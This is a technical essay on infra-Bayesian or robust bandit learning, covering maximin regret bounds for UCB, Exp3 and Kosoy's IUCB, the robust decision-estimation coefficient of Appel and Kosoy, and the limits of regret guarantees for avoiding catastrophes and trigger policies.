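Algorithms for adversarial bandits improve the rate to √T, with regret measured against the best fixed arm in hindsight. Kosoy points out that this benchmark isn't defined for an infra-bandit, because Murphy chooses no outcomes for arms that the agent didn't pull. We can supply the missing outcomes by drawing one for every arm before each round, from the distribution that Murphy would use if the agent pulled that arm, and showing the agent only the outcome of the arm it pulls. The agent's experience has the same distribution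 as before, but we now have a reward for every arm in every round.

Exp3's expected total reward is at least the expected sum of arm 1's entries in this table, minus √(2KT ln K). That expected sum is at least Tv, so the maximin regret is at most √(2KT ln K), or about 167 for two arms and 10,000 steps. This bound is within a logarithmic factor of the √(KT) lower bound.

Randomizing isn't necessary for this rate. UCB, with its bonus of √(ln T/n) after n pulls, also achieves it up to a logarithm. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, arm 1's index never falls below v, so every arm has an index of at least v when the agent picks it. After n pulls, that arm has therefore given at least nv − √(n ln T) in total. Adding up the arms as in step 3 gives a maximin regret of at most

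√(KT ln T) + K + 1,

or about 432 in the same example. For an ordinary bandit, maximin regret is just regret, so this short argument also reduces UCB's gap-free guarantee from 1,720 to 432. The adversary that forces linear *hindsight* regret on UCB, by making whichever lever it pulls pay nothing, causes no maximin regret, because every lever then has a guarantee of zero.

Logarithmic regret is harder to obtain than in ordinary bandits. Suppose the class contains the two-lever law above and its mirror image, which swaps the intervals. Under each law, the levers' guarantees differ by 0.1, and ordinary levers with that gap would allow regret of order ln T. But under either law, Murphy can set the maximin lever to 0.4 and the other only 0.0074 lower. The bird then faces one of two ordinary bandits that are hard to tell apart, and for any policy the regret over 10,000 steps is at least about 18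 under one of the laws. If Murphy chooses the difference according to T, this lower bound grows like √T.

### Infinitely many arms

Kosoy's traffic light example shows what these methods leave out. In a simplified city, two roads lead from a neighbourhood, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. An arm sets four durations, one for red and one for green at each intersection. The outcome is the number of trips on each road, and the loss is the total waiting time. The probability that a driver meets a red light is the fraction of the cycle that is red, and a driver who meets one waits half its duration on average.

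Suppose each cycle lasts 60 seconds, with 0.6 leisure trips and 0.2 trips on the crossing road, in some unit of traffic. If beach drivers get 20 seconds of red and cinema drivers get 40, their average waits are 3.3 and 13.3 seconds. The total wait is 5.3 if all leisure drivers go to the beach and 11.3 if they all go to the cinema, so the guarantee is 11.3, the worse of the two. With 24 seconds of red for leisure drivers at both intersections, the total is 7.2 however the leisure trips divide, and no other setting with this cycle guarantees a lower total. The agent only has to learn the two averages, 0.6 and 0.2, to find this setting.

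Kosoy rules out adversarial bandits here because the reward need not vary smoothly between the infinitely many settings. For example, drivers might change their route abruptly when a light's duration crosses some threshold. The objection holds for hindsight regret, but for maximin regret only the *guarantee* has to vary smoothly, and in this example it does. The agent could therefore allow k values for each duration and run Exp3 on the k⁴ combinations. Ignoring logarithms, this has regret of order k²√T, plus a rounding loss of order T/k. With the best k, the total regret is of order T^{5/6}. With 20 durations it would be of order T^{21/22}, so the method is nearly useless in a real city.

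### Laws given by linear equations

Kosoy's thesis obtains a √N rate over N steps by assuming structure in the laws instead of in the rewards.

1. A law restricts only the expected outcome for each arm. Any distribution with a permitted mean is allowed.
2. The permitted means are the points where a flat (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) meets the set of possible outcomes D. A law therefore consists of equations, not inequalities.
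3. The reward is a convex function of the outcome and never changes faster than the outcome does. By Jensen's inequality, the worst distribution with a given mean then earns at least the reward at that mean, so Murphy gains nothing by adding noise.
4. The coefficients of the equations depend linearly on an unknown parameter vector θ. They may depend on the arm in more complicated ways.

The traffic law fits, with one equation for the leisure trips and one for the crossing road. Conditional probabilities fit too. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor treats a patient whose symptom B is unpredictable, but the probability of symptom C given B follows a known form with unknown parameters. If C occurs half the time when B does, then P(B and C) = 0.5·P(B), which is a linear equation in the probabilities of the combinations of B and C.

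Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, is a version of UCB for such laws. It keeps the set of laws that the data haven't ruled out, chooses the one with the highest guaranteed value, and plays that law's best arm repeatedly. When the average outcome is further from the means the law permits than noise can explain, IUCB removes the laws this average contradicts and begins a new cycle.

Much of the analysis is classical. An Azuma–Hoeffding argument shows that the true law stays in the confidence set with high probability, so the value of the chosen law is at least the true value V. During a cycle of τ steps, the average outcome stays within about η/√τ of a permitted mean, where η sets the confidence margin. The reward therefore falls short of τV by at most about η√τ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total shortfall over J cycles totaling N steps is at most about η√(JN).

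This gives a √N rate only if J grows very slowly, and the argument that it does is geometric. Each completed cycle confines θ to a thin slab that excludes the law the agent had been following. In a fixed number of dimensions, such cuts can shrink the set of remaining parameters only about ln N times before the set is smaller than the noise.

The thesis also gives a bound that grows only logarithmically with N if there is a gap. The cycle argument suggests that the relevant gap is one where no law that recommends a different arm has a promised value between V and V + g. If the chosen law's promised value is at least V + g, a cycle of τ steps loses at most about η√τ − gτ, which never exceeds η²/(4g). The mirrored lever laws have no such gap, because both have a promised value of exactly 0.4.

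### What the geometry adds to the bound

Kosoy's bound contains two parameters with no counterpart in the theory of ordinary linear bandits. One of them, R, is a generalized condition number, which controls how errors in the equations translate into distances between outcomes. Suppose two equations fix the values of y₁ + y₂ and y₁ + 1.01y₂. An average outcome that violates each equation by 0.001, in opposite directions, is about 0.28 away from the point that satisfies both.

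S is a generalized sine, which measures how sharply the flat cuts through D. It is the largest number such that, for every point of the flat outside D, the distance to D is at least S times the distance to the permitted means. If D is a disc of radius 1 and the flat is a line, S is 1 when the line passes through the centre, 0.2 when it passes 0.98 from the centre, and 0 when it only touches the disc.

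To see how S affects regret, suppose the average outcome p is at distance ε from the flat, and let q be the nearest point of the flat. If q is in D, it is a permitted mean. If not, q is within ε of D, because p is in D, and so within ε/S of a permitted mean. Either way, p is within ε(1 + 1/S) of a permitted mean, and the reward falls short of the guarantee by at most that much. With ε = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.02 for the line through the centre and 0.06 for the other line.

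### Inequalities on the reward

Assumption 2 allows equations but not inequalities such as "this lever's expected reward is at least 0.4", which may seem the most natural kind of law. If the agent sees only its reward, D is an interval, and a flat meets it in a single point or the whole interval. Assumption 2 then allows only an ordinary bandit or total ignorance. However, Kosoy reports that simple classes of inequalities on expected reward often have poor regret bounds.

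This example shows why. Each arm is a direction x in D-dimensional space. Under the law with parameter θ, also a direction, the expected reward of arm x is at least (1 + x·θ)/2. The best arm is x = θ, which guarantees a reward of 1. Murphy gives a reward of exactly 0.75 on every arm whose guarantee is lower than that. Until the agent picks an arm within 60 degrees of θ, it learns only that each arm it tried was farther away than that. In 101 dimensions, fewer than three directions in ten million are that close. If θ is random, a million pulls include one with probability at most 0.29, so the average regret is at least 0.17 per step.

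If the law were an equation, with an expected reward of exactly (1 + x·θ)/2, the agent could estimate each coordinate of θ by pulling the arm along that axis about 700 times. Its average regret per step would be about 0.07 over a million steps and would tend to zero over longer horizons. Under the inequality, these pulls need not reveal θ, because Murphy can give bad arms more reward than the law requires.

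For a general angle φ, the search takes about φ^{−(D−1)} pulls, and each adds about φ²/4 to the regret. If φ is chosen so that the search takes about N pulls, the total regret is of order N^{(D−3)/(D−1)}, the same rate as Kosoy's lower bound for laws that confine outcomes to one side of a plane.

The example also shows that a √N bound has to depend on S. Let the agent see a second number s, either 0 or 1, and let the law be the equation

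expected reward = (1 + x·θ)/2 + M·(expected value of s).

The guarantees are unchanged, but the agent can now detect Murphy's generosity through s. With M equal to ten million, S is about 10⁻⁷, and Murphy can keep the reward at 0.75 while producing so few ones that the agent has at most a 0.075 probability of seeing any in a million steps. The agent's regret is then still at least 0.16 per step. An inequality therefore behaves like an equation whose flat is almost parallel to an edge of D.

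Some laws about rewards alone do satisfy the assumptions. Kosoy records the reward r and its powers, so a law can be an equation about moments. For example, if the expected value of r² is 0.25 and r lies between 0 and 1, the expected reward can be anything from 0.25 to 0.5.

### Computing the policy

IUCB has to search an infinite set of laws for the most promising one, and the thesis doesn't show how to do this quickly. Appel and Kosoy later improved the regret bound but didn't address computation either. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first polynomial-time algorithm for a class of this kind. ("Robust bandit" is the newer name for an infra-bandit.) In this class, arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear, and each law is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the expected outcome.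 The algorithm's regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, with a coefficient polynomial in the dimensions, the range of rewards and 1/S. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case, so no algorithm can improve on the √T rate.

The first, simpler learner has regret of order T^{2/3}. It combines the number 1, the arm and the average outcome into a vector w with q coordinates. Apart from noise, the true law confines w to an unknown subspace. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of vectors that it considers possible. The ellipsoid starts as a tiny ball, so the learner initially assumes that Murphy has almost no freedom. It plays one arm for a block of n steps and enlarges the ellipsoid if the resulting w lies outside it. The learner never learns about freedom that Murphy doesn't use, but it doesn't need to.

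A determinant argument like the one for linear bandits limits the number of enlargements. Each more than doubles the determinant of the matrix that defines the ellipsoid, while the vectors have length at most √3, so J enlargements require

J ≤ q log₂(1 + 3Jn/q).

With q = 5, T = 10¹² and n = T^{2/3} = 10⁸, the ellipsoid grows in at most 166 of the 10,000 blocks. Regret may be large in those blocks, but in the others it is of order 1/√n per step. Total regret is therefore of order n + T/√n, and choosing n = T^{2/3} makes the two terms equal.

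Kosoy and Pathak require an efficient learner to have regret of at most a polynomial times T^{1−α} for some fixed α > 0. If they required only sublinear regret, a learner that needs exponential time could count as efficient by postponing its calculations until T was large enough for their running time to be polynomial in T. They also prove that several small generalizations of their class are NP-hard, so a class of laws can have a good regret bound but no efficient algorithm that achieves it.

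## The decision-estimation coefficient and its robust version

UCB, Exp3 and IUCB each have their own regret proof, whereas the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) lets one proof cover many problems. It measures how much reward an agent must give up while it cannot yet tell apart hypotheses that nearly match its predictions. Dylan Foster, Sham Kakade, Jian Qian and Alexander Rakhlin introduced it for ordinary environments in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), and Appel and Kosoy extended it to laws.

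### Hellinger distance

The DEC needs a measure of how easily data tell two distributions apart. The squared Hellinger distance between P and Q is

H²(P, Q) = 1 − the sum over outcomes x of √(p(x)q(x)).

The squared Hellinger distance is 0 if P and Q are equal and 1 if no outcome can occur under both. For two levers that pay with probabilities 0.49 and 0.51, it is 0.0002. Unlike KL divergence, it doesn't depend on the order of P and Q and is never infinite. For a lever that never pays and one that pays 1% of the time, it is 0.005 in either order.

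If the probability of some event differs by d between P and Q, then

d² ≤ 2H²(P, Q) ≤ KL(P, Q).

By the left inequality, no test can easily separate distributions that are close in Hellinger distance, which is what lower bounds need. By the right one, an estimator with small KL errors also has small Hellinger errors, which is what upper bounds need. (Foster and co-authors define the squared distance as 2H². The formulas below use Appel and Kosoy's H², with constants converted.)

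### The DEC of a small bandit

Suppose an agent has an estimate f̂(a) of each arm's mean reward. For a bandit, the DEC at this estimate is

min over p, max over f, of: regret of p under f − γ·(average of (f(a) − f̂(a))² when p chooses a).

The agent picks probabilities p for its next pull, and an opponent picks the true mean rewards f. The opponent wants the regret to be large, but incurs a penalty if pulls from p would contradict the estimate. The number γ sets how much regret each unit of information offsets. The DEC is therefore small if the agent's pulls would soon distinguish the estimate from any f that gives the agent a large regret.

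*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* proves that for K arms this DEC is exactly (K − 1)/(4γ), whatever the estimates are. The best p gives arm i probability 1/(λ + 4γgᵢ), where gᵢ is the estimated gap between arm i and the best arm, and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. With estimates of 0.6 and 0.5 and γ = 10, the bird pulls the first lever with probability 0.81 and the second with probability 0.19. The opponent can then get at most 0.025, which it reaches, for example, by setting the true means to 0.55 and 0.71. With γ = 100, the probability of pulling the second lever falls to 0.024 and the DEC falls to 0.0025.

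The estimation-to-decisions algorithm (E2D) repeats three steps.

1. An estimator turns the history so far into an estimate.
2. The agent computes the p that attains the minimum in the DEC at that estimate.
3. It draws an arm from p and passes the result back to the estimator.

By the definition of the DEC, the regret in each round is at most the DEC plus γ times the expected squared error of the estimate. Regret over T rounds is therefore at most T times the DEC plus γ times the total error. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and there are M hypotheses. If the agent starts with equal weights and uses the posterior average as its estimate, the total squared error is at most ½ ln M in expectation. With the best γ, the expected regret is at most

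√((K − 1)T ln M/2),

or about 557 for 10 levers, 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 rounds. This looks much like Thompson sampling's bound of √(KHT/2), with ln M in place of the entropy H, but it holds for each hypothesis separately and not only on average over a prior.

When the agent observes more than its mean reward, the DEC replaces the squared error with H² between the predicted and true distributions of everything the agent observes. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* uses a bandit to show why this matters. Every lever has normally distributed rewards with mean 1/2, except a special lever that gives 0 or 1 and has mean 3/4. A single pull of the special lever identifies it, because a normal variable almost never equals 0 or 1. If there are 10 levers and none is special under the estimate, pulling them uniformly at random gives a regret of 0.225 and an average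 H² of 0.1. The DEC at that estimate is therefore zero once γ reaches 2.25, and the resulting regret bound doesn't grow with T. E2D can also make use of levers that have low rewards but reveal which lever is best, whereas UCB and Thompson sampling never pull them.

### How close the classical bounds are

Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, replace the penalty with a hard limit. For each p, the constrained DEC at ε takes the largest regret among hypotheses whose average squared Hellinger distance from the estimate is at most ε², then minimizes over p. Up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least T times the constrained DEC at ε = 1/√T. A refined version of E2D achieves regret of T times the constrained DEC at ε = √(E/T), where E is the total estimation error, which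 is at most about ln M. For K-armed bandits the constrained DEC is of order ε√K, so the lower bound is the familiar √(KT).

Foster and colleagues leave open a gap between their upper and lower bounds, because only the upper bound includes the estimation error. Both bounds also assume realizability.

Later papers adapt the coefficient to other guarantees and kinds of estimate. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) connects it to lower bounds on loss that hold with a given probability. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) replaces the information term with a measure of how well the agent's choices cover those of its competitors, so the agent can use estimators fitted to stored data. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) develops a version for Markov decision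 processes with an adversary.

### From distributions to credal sets

To extend the DEC to laws, Appel and Kosoy need a distance between credal sets. They define the squared distance *from* Ψ *to* Φ as the maximum of H²(P, Φ) over P in Ψ, where H²(P, Φ) is the squared distance from P to the nearest member of Φ. Suppose an agent estimates that a lever pays with probability 0.5, and a law allows anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The distance from the estimate to the law is zero, but the squared distance from the law to the estimate is 0.005. E2D uses only the distance from the estimate to the law, because data that fit the estimate can never refute the law.

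The regret term also changes, to V − f̂, where V is the best reward that the law guarantees and f̂ is the average reward that the *estimate* predicts under p. Subtracting the law's own worst case would be wrong, since the actual reward may be higher than that.

Appel and Kosoy soften the constrained DEC's limit because they could not prove a regret guarantee for laws beyond it. In their fuzzy DEC, the opponent spreads a total weight of at most 1 over the laws and receives the weighted sum of the regret terms as its payoff. The weighted sum of squared distances must be at most ε², so a law at squared distance 2ε² can still count with weight one half.

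For example, suppose exactly one of 1,000 levers pays, and it pays every time, but the current estimate is that none does. If the agent pulls levers uniformly at random, every hypothesis is at an average squared distance of 0.001 from the estimate. With ε = 0.0038 (ε² is about 0.0000145), all of them are beyond the limit, so the constrained DEC at this estimate is zero. In the fuzzy DEC, they have a total weight of 0.0145, and since the regret is 1 under each, its value is 0.0145.

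The fuzzy DEC of a class is its largest value over all estimates. For infra-bandits with K arms, it is at most √(2K)·ε.

1. Suppose a law's best arm is i, and the law guarantees x more on that arm than the estimate predicts. Every distribution that the law permits then differs from the estimate by at least x in mean reward, so the squared distance on arm i is at least x²/2.
2. For a compact class, the fuzzy DEC equals the smallest value over γ of the penalized DEC (or zero, if that is larger) plus γε². The penalized regret is at most f̂(i) − f̂ + x − γpᵢx²/2, and the terms containing x never exceed 1/(2γpᵢ).
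3. If pᵢ = 1/(λ + 2γgᵢ), the resulting bound is the same for every arm and equals K/(2γ).
4. Adding γε² and choosing the best γ gives √(2K)·ε.

### Inaccuracy and optimism

E2D for laws needs an estimator with two guarantees. The *inaccuracy bound* β limits the total squared distance from the estimates to any true law. The *optimism bound* α limits the total amount by which the estimates overstate the agent's expected reward. Each must hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

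For ordinary environments, small inaccuracy implies small optimism, because a nearly correct distribution has a nearly correct mean. This implication fails for laws. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a law that guarantees at least 0.7 on an arm whose actual reward is 0.8, while the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction satisfies the law, so the inaccuracy is zero. But if another arm has a guarantee of 0.85, the agent may keep choosing the first arm, with a regret of 0.05 per round that never shrinks.

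*With ε = √(β/T), the maximin regret of E2D over T rounds is at most 2T times the fuzzy DEC at ε, plus α + 2Tδ.*

1. In each round, the shortfall from V is the shortfall of the predicted reward from V, plus the amount by which the prediction overstates the true expected reward. The overstatements add up to at most α.
2. Let d be the average squared distance from the estimate to the true law in some round. If d is at most ε², the opponent can give this law full weight, so the predicted shortfall is at most the fuzzy DEC. Otherwise the law can have weight ε²/d, and the predicted shortfall is at most d/ε² times the fuzzy DEC.
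3. In both cases the multiplier is at most 1 + d/ε². Over T rounds these add up to at most T + β/ε² = 2T.
4. Each estimation guarantee fails with probability at most δ, and a failure costs at most T.

The algorithm also discards any law whose accumulated distance exceeds β, which happens to a true law with probability at most δ.

### A prediction market as an estimator

Appel and Kosoy's robust universal estimator works like a prediction market. Each law has a bettor, whose wealth plays the role of a posterior weight, and the market's odds are the estimate. If the odds already satisfy a law, its bettor doesn't bet. Otherwise the bettor backs the permitted distribution q nearest to the market's distribution m. After outcome o, the bettor's wealth grows or shrinks by the factor

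√(q(o)/m(o)) + H²(m, q).

The market sets its odds to minimize the wealth-weighted sum of squared distances to the laws, apart from a small adjustment for optimism. At that minimum, the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. Suppose one law requires a lever to release a seed with probability at least 0.7, another requires at most 0.3, and their bettors are equally rich. By symmetry, the market's probability is 0.5. A seed multiplies the first bettor's wealth by 1.204 and the second's by 0.796, which leaves their total wealth unchanged. Without a seed, the two factors swap.

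The inaccuracy bound follows because no bettor can own more than all the wealth.

1. With M laws, each law's bettor starts with wealth 1/(2M), and the total is always 1. The bettor's wealth can therefore grow by a factor of at most 2M.
2. If the law is true and the average squared distance in some round is d, the expected reciprocal of the bettor's factor is at most 1 − d. This uses the convexity of the credal set. Any permitted distribution that Murphy chooses is at least as good for the bettor, by this measure, as q itself.
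3. By Markov's inequality, the total of the distances d is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most ln(2M) + ln(1/δ).

Step 2 also protects true laws, which ordinary posterior sampling couldn't do. The reciprocal of a true law's wealth is a supermartingale, so the probability that the wealth ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%. This bound holds no matter how long Murphy imitates a sharper, false law.

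To control optimism, a pessimistic bettor starts with almost half the wealth and profits whenever rewards are lower than predicted. This bettor's wealth can only about double, so the predictions can exceed the rewards received by at most 2√(T ln 2) in total. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality adds √(2T ln(1/δ)) for luck. (One more bettor, with a tiny stake on the uniform distribution, prevents division by zero.)

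### The bound in numbers

For 1,000 laws, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, the inaccuracy bound is ln(2,000,000), or about 14.5. The optimism term is about 5,400 (1,665 + 3,717), and the failure term is 2,000. Together, these two terms add only about 0.007 per round.

The DEC term determines whether the bound is informative. Here ε is about 0.0038. If the fuzzy DEC at that ε is 0.5 or more, the bound exceeds a million and is vacuous. For infra-bandits with two levers, the fuzzy DEC is at most 2ε, so the DEC term is about 15,200 and the whole bound is about 22,600. The short argument for UCB gave a bound of about 5,260 for the same problem, and that bound doesn't depend on the number of laws. E2D therefore offers no improvement for a small bandit. It helps in problems with too many arms to try, where UCB's bound is useless.

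A smaller δ doesn't help much. With δ = 1/T the failure term falls to 2, but the other terms grow and the total rises to about 25,400.

### Power-law learnability

Appel and Kosoy give some necessary conditions and some sufficient conditions for their stricter, uniform kind of learnability, which requires worst-case regret of order T^p for some p < 1.

- If the fuzzy DEC is at most a constant times some positive power of ε, *and* an estimator exists whose inaccuracy and optimism grow more slowly than T by a power, then E2D learns the class.
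- If the fuzzy DEC shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm learns it.

In this sense the fuzzy DEC characterizes power-law learnability when estimation is possible. Learning does not require estimation, however. Suppose an agent knows that one lever always pays and that infinitely many others never do, but each of the others switches a lamp on or off according to an unknown pattern. The agent has no regret if it always pulls the first lever, yet no estimator can predict the lamps if the agent keeps trying new levers.

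The upper and lower bounds give the same condition for whether a class is learnable but different learning rates. The table omits logarithms and estimation error in the exponents. Its last column uses the numbers above and assumes that the fuzzy DEC exactly equals the expression shown.

| Fuzzy DEC | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret | DEC term after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
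| ε | T^{1/2} | none | 7,600 |
| ε^{1/2} | T^{3/4} | T^{1/2} | 123,000 |
| ε^{1/3} | T^{5/6} | T^{3/4} | 312,000 |

If the fuzzy DEC scales as ε^q, the upper bound has exponent 1 − q/2, and the lower bound's exponent approaches 1 − q/(2(1 − q)). The lower bound's exponent reaches zero at q = 2/3, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound for larger q. In the classical theory, the upper and lower exponents match.

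We can also use the fuzzy DEC to detect classes that are learnable only in the limit. Suppose there are infinitely many levers and, under hypothesis k, only lever k gives a reward. An agent that tries the levers in order eventually succeeds under every hypothesis, but no fixed number of rounds is enough for all hypotheses. With K such levers, the fuzzy DEC at the estimate that no lever gives a reward is the smaller of Kε² and 1. With infinitely many levers, it is 1 for every ε.

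### Infinite classes and robust linear bandits

The market needs a finite list of laws. For an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy use the covering number N(r), the smallest number of laws from the class such that every other law is within Hellinger distance r of one of them on every arm. They then enlarge each law in the cover to permit every distribution within r of it. If some law in the class is true, at least one enlarged law is true as well, and the market can find it. The inaccuracy bound becomes

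2 ln(2N(r)/δ) + 8Tr²

for the best choice of r. The paper summarizes covering numbers by a dimension, which it prints as the limit of N(r)/ln(1/r). The formula lacks a logarithm. A line segment that needs 1/r points would have infinite dimension as printed, whereas ln N(r)/ln(1/r) correctly gives 1. The paper's later calculations use ln N(r), so the slip does no harm.

For laws given by linear equations, the setting of Kosoy's thesis, Appel and Kosoy bound the fuzzy DEC by

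16(1/S + 1)R√(WZ)·ε ln(1/ε).

The resulting regret is of order Z(1/S + 1)R√(WT), up to logarithms, where Z is the dimension of the space of laws, W is the number of equations for each arm, and R and S are Kosoy's condition number and sine. Kosoy's earlier bound had Z² in place of Z. The constant 16 seems to be wrong, though this doesn't affect the rate. The factors in the last line of the proof are √2, 7 and 2.6, and their product is about 26.

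The constant affects when the bound becomes useful, which is late in either case. With Z = 10, W = 2 and the most favourable values R = S = 1, the guarantee is vacuous until about 8 billion rounds with the constant 26, and until nearly 3 billion with 16.

### Robust Markov decision processes

In a robust Markov decision process, each state–action pair has a credal set over the next reward and state. To apply E2D, Appel and Kosoy treat a whole episode as one round, so an "arm" is a policy for the episode and the outcome is everything that happens in it. They modify the distance to add up the prediction errors at each step.

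The class of all such processes is too large to estimate directly, so the proof replaces each process with a simpler law. For one recommended action in each state, this law requires the expected reward plus a value assigned to the next state to be at least some number. For the bird with two rooms, it might require that the expected seed from pulling lever 1 in the good room, plus the value assigned to the next room, is at least 0.6. The simpler law is true whenever the original is, and low regret on it implies low regret on the original.

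This leads to the bound of order H√(S³AT) mentioned earlier, for T episodes of H steps. The bound assumes that Murphy always has some permitted behaviour that limits the expected remaining reward in the episode to 1. Tian and colleagues, whose exponential lower bound for hindsight regret motivated the maximin benchmark, had a bound of order H²(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}, where one factor of H comes from a different reward scale. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions.

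Appel and Kosoy do not give an efficient algorithm for either problem. The market needs a bettor for every law in the cover, and in the ten-dimensional example above, their covering bound implies that the cover could contain about 10¹¹⁴ laws at 8 billion rounds. E2D must also solve a minimax problem over all the remaining laws in every round. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm avoids both steps, but only for its narrower class of linear laws. For robust Markov decision processes, Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T.

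## What a regret guarantee does not say about safety

Suppose someone overcomes these computational obstacles and builds an agent whose regret over T steps is at most C√T on every hypothesis in its class. This bound alone does not imply that the agent avoids catastrophes, acts well at every step, copes with worlds outside the class or behaves as people would want.

### Catastrophes and single steps

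A regret bound limits the sum of losses over all steps. With C = 1 and a million steps, a bound of C√T allows a total loss of 1,000, which could be a thousand catastrophes, each with a loss of 1. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore require the total probability of catastrophe to tend to zero, which is stronger than requiring a falling average.

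The bound also does not restrict when the agent makes mistakes, so it may take the worst possible action 1,000 times at any points in the run. If the bound is on expected regret, the agent may take the worst action at every step in one run out of a thousand. A uniform-PAC guarantee would limit the number of large errors, but only with high probability.

If a catastrophe ends all later reward, the regret bound does limit its probability. Suppose the agent would otherwise earn 0.5 per step. A probability p of dying in the first half of the T steps reduces expected reward by at least pT/4, so p is at most 0.004. But an agent that is certain to die 2,000 steps before the end loses only 1,000 in reward, which the bound allows.

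Low regret can even require a catastrophe. In a bandit from *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, each pull of the better-paying lever can also cause a catastrophe with a reward of −1,000. In a safe world it can't. The published regrets fit runs of 100 steps and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, so the trapped lever is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull. (Dividing by 1,001 converts these regrets to the usual scale.)

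*Any policy with sublinear regret in the safe worlds causes a catastrophe in the risky ones with probability tending to one.*

1. In a safe world, every pull of the worse lever loses 0.4. For any fixed n, the probability that the agent pulls the better lever fewer than n times must therefore tend to zero as T grows.
2. A history without a catastrophe is never more likely in a risky world than in the matching safe one. In a risky world, the probability of avoiding catastrophe with fewer than n pulls therefore tends to zero too.
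3. The probability of avoiding catastrophe with n or more pulls is at most 0.99ⁿ, which is as small as we like for large n.

Such a policy can still have low regret in the risky worlds. An agent that pulls the higher-reward lever until the first catastrophe and then switches has an expected regret of at most about 960 from those pulls, no matter how long it runs.

### The trap-bandit experiment

All the agents in the experiment gave equal prior weight to the two arrangements of the levers. The Bayesian agents also assigned a probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no such probability and rated each lever by the kind of world in which that lever did worse. The table shows the results for agents that always chose the lever they rated highest.

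| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling hardly helped the agent with the wrong prior, whose catastrophe rate was still 0.645. Under that prior, the higher-reward lever is probably safe, and each pull without a catastrophe raises that probability. Only a catastrophe lowers it, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls is 0.63.

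The correct prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian method, and a much less accurate prior might have been enough. Suppose a Bayesian agent knows which lever pays more often and assigns probability w to a risky world. That lever is then worth 0.7 − 10w, which is less than the other lever's 0.3 once w exceeds 0.04, so the agent avoids it. The experiment shows the danger of a prior that almost excludes the risk. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids that danger because its designers included risky worlds among its hypotheses.

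In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret over 100 steps is 39.6 relative to a policy that knows the true world, which corresponds to pulling the worse lever 99 times. Its regret is linear, as noted in the paper, so over 10,000 steps it would be about 4,000. The agent still meets the maximin benchmark of 0.3 per step. By the argument above, any agent that keeps the probability of catastrophe in risky worlds below some fixed level under one must have linear regret in safe worlds.

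### Triggers outside the class

The earlier policy that plays the bad action Y until an alternating pattern breaks, and the good action X after that, comes from *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. To check that it spends few steps on Y in any bandit, suppose the bandit shows 0 after Y with probability q. The expected number of steps on Y is

1 + q + q(1 − q) + q²(1 − q) + … = (1 + q)/(1 − q + q²).

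This reaches its maximum of 2.15 when q is about 0.73. The policy therefore easily meets a √T bound on every bandit, although it fails permanently in the alternating world.

The trigger does not have to be exact. For example, the policy could play Y until the number of repeated observations exceeds 10 plus a tenth of the number of steps. In a fair-coin bandit, the policy stops playing Y after fewer than 30 steps on average, and repeats are more frequent in any other bandit. But in a world where observations alternate except for 5% random repeats, the policy has about a one-in-a-million chance of ever stopping.

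Adding the alternating world to the class removes this trigger but not others. Even if the class contains every finite-state communicating POMDP, none of them is likely to produce for long the sequence with 1 at square-free positions (those not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1) and 0 elsewhere. A policy can therefore learn the class and still play Y forever on this sequence. The essay's author concedes that such policies look contrived. Excluding them would require a separate theorem about which policies training produces.

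### What laws exclude

Laws exclude some triggers because Murphy has a reason to exploit them. Suppose an observation of 1 adds 0.8 to the loss, action Y adds 0.2, and actions don't affect observations.

A class of infra-bandits still permits the alternating trigger. The only infra-bandit that the alternating world satisfies puts no constraint on the observations, so it guarantees only that the loss is at most 0.8 per step. An agent stuck on Y loses 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 per step, which is within the guarantee. Murphy would do better by always showing 1 than by alternating to keep the agent on Y. If a law instead caps the probability of a 1 at, say, 0.75, Murphy can keep the pattern going for only about 8 steps on average.

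We now add to the class the law that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0 and the others are unconstrained. Under this law, at most two thirds of the observations can be 1, so always playing X guarantees a loss of at most 0.533 per step. The square-free sequence satisfies the law, and 60.8% of its observations are 1. Against an agent with the square-free trigger, Murphy can produce this sequence and cause a loss of 0.486 + 0.2 = 0.686 per step. The agent's regret is then at least 0.15 per step, so no policy that learns the class can have this trigger.

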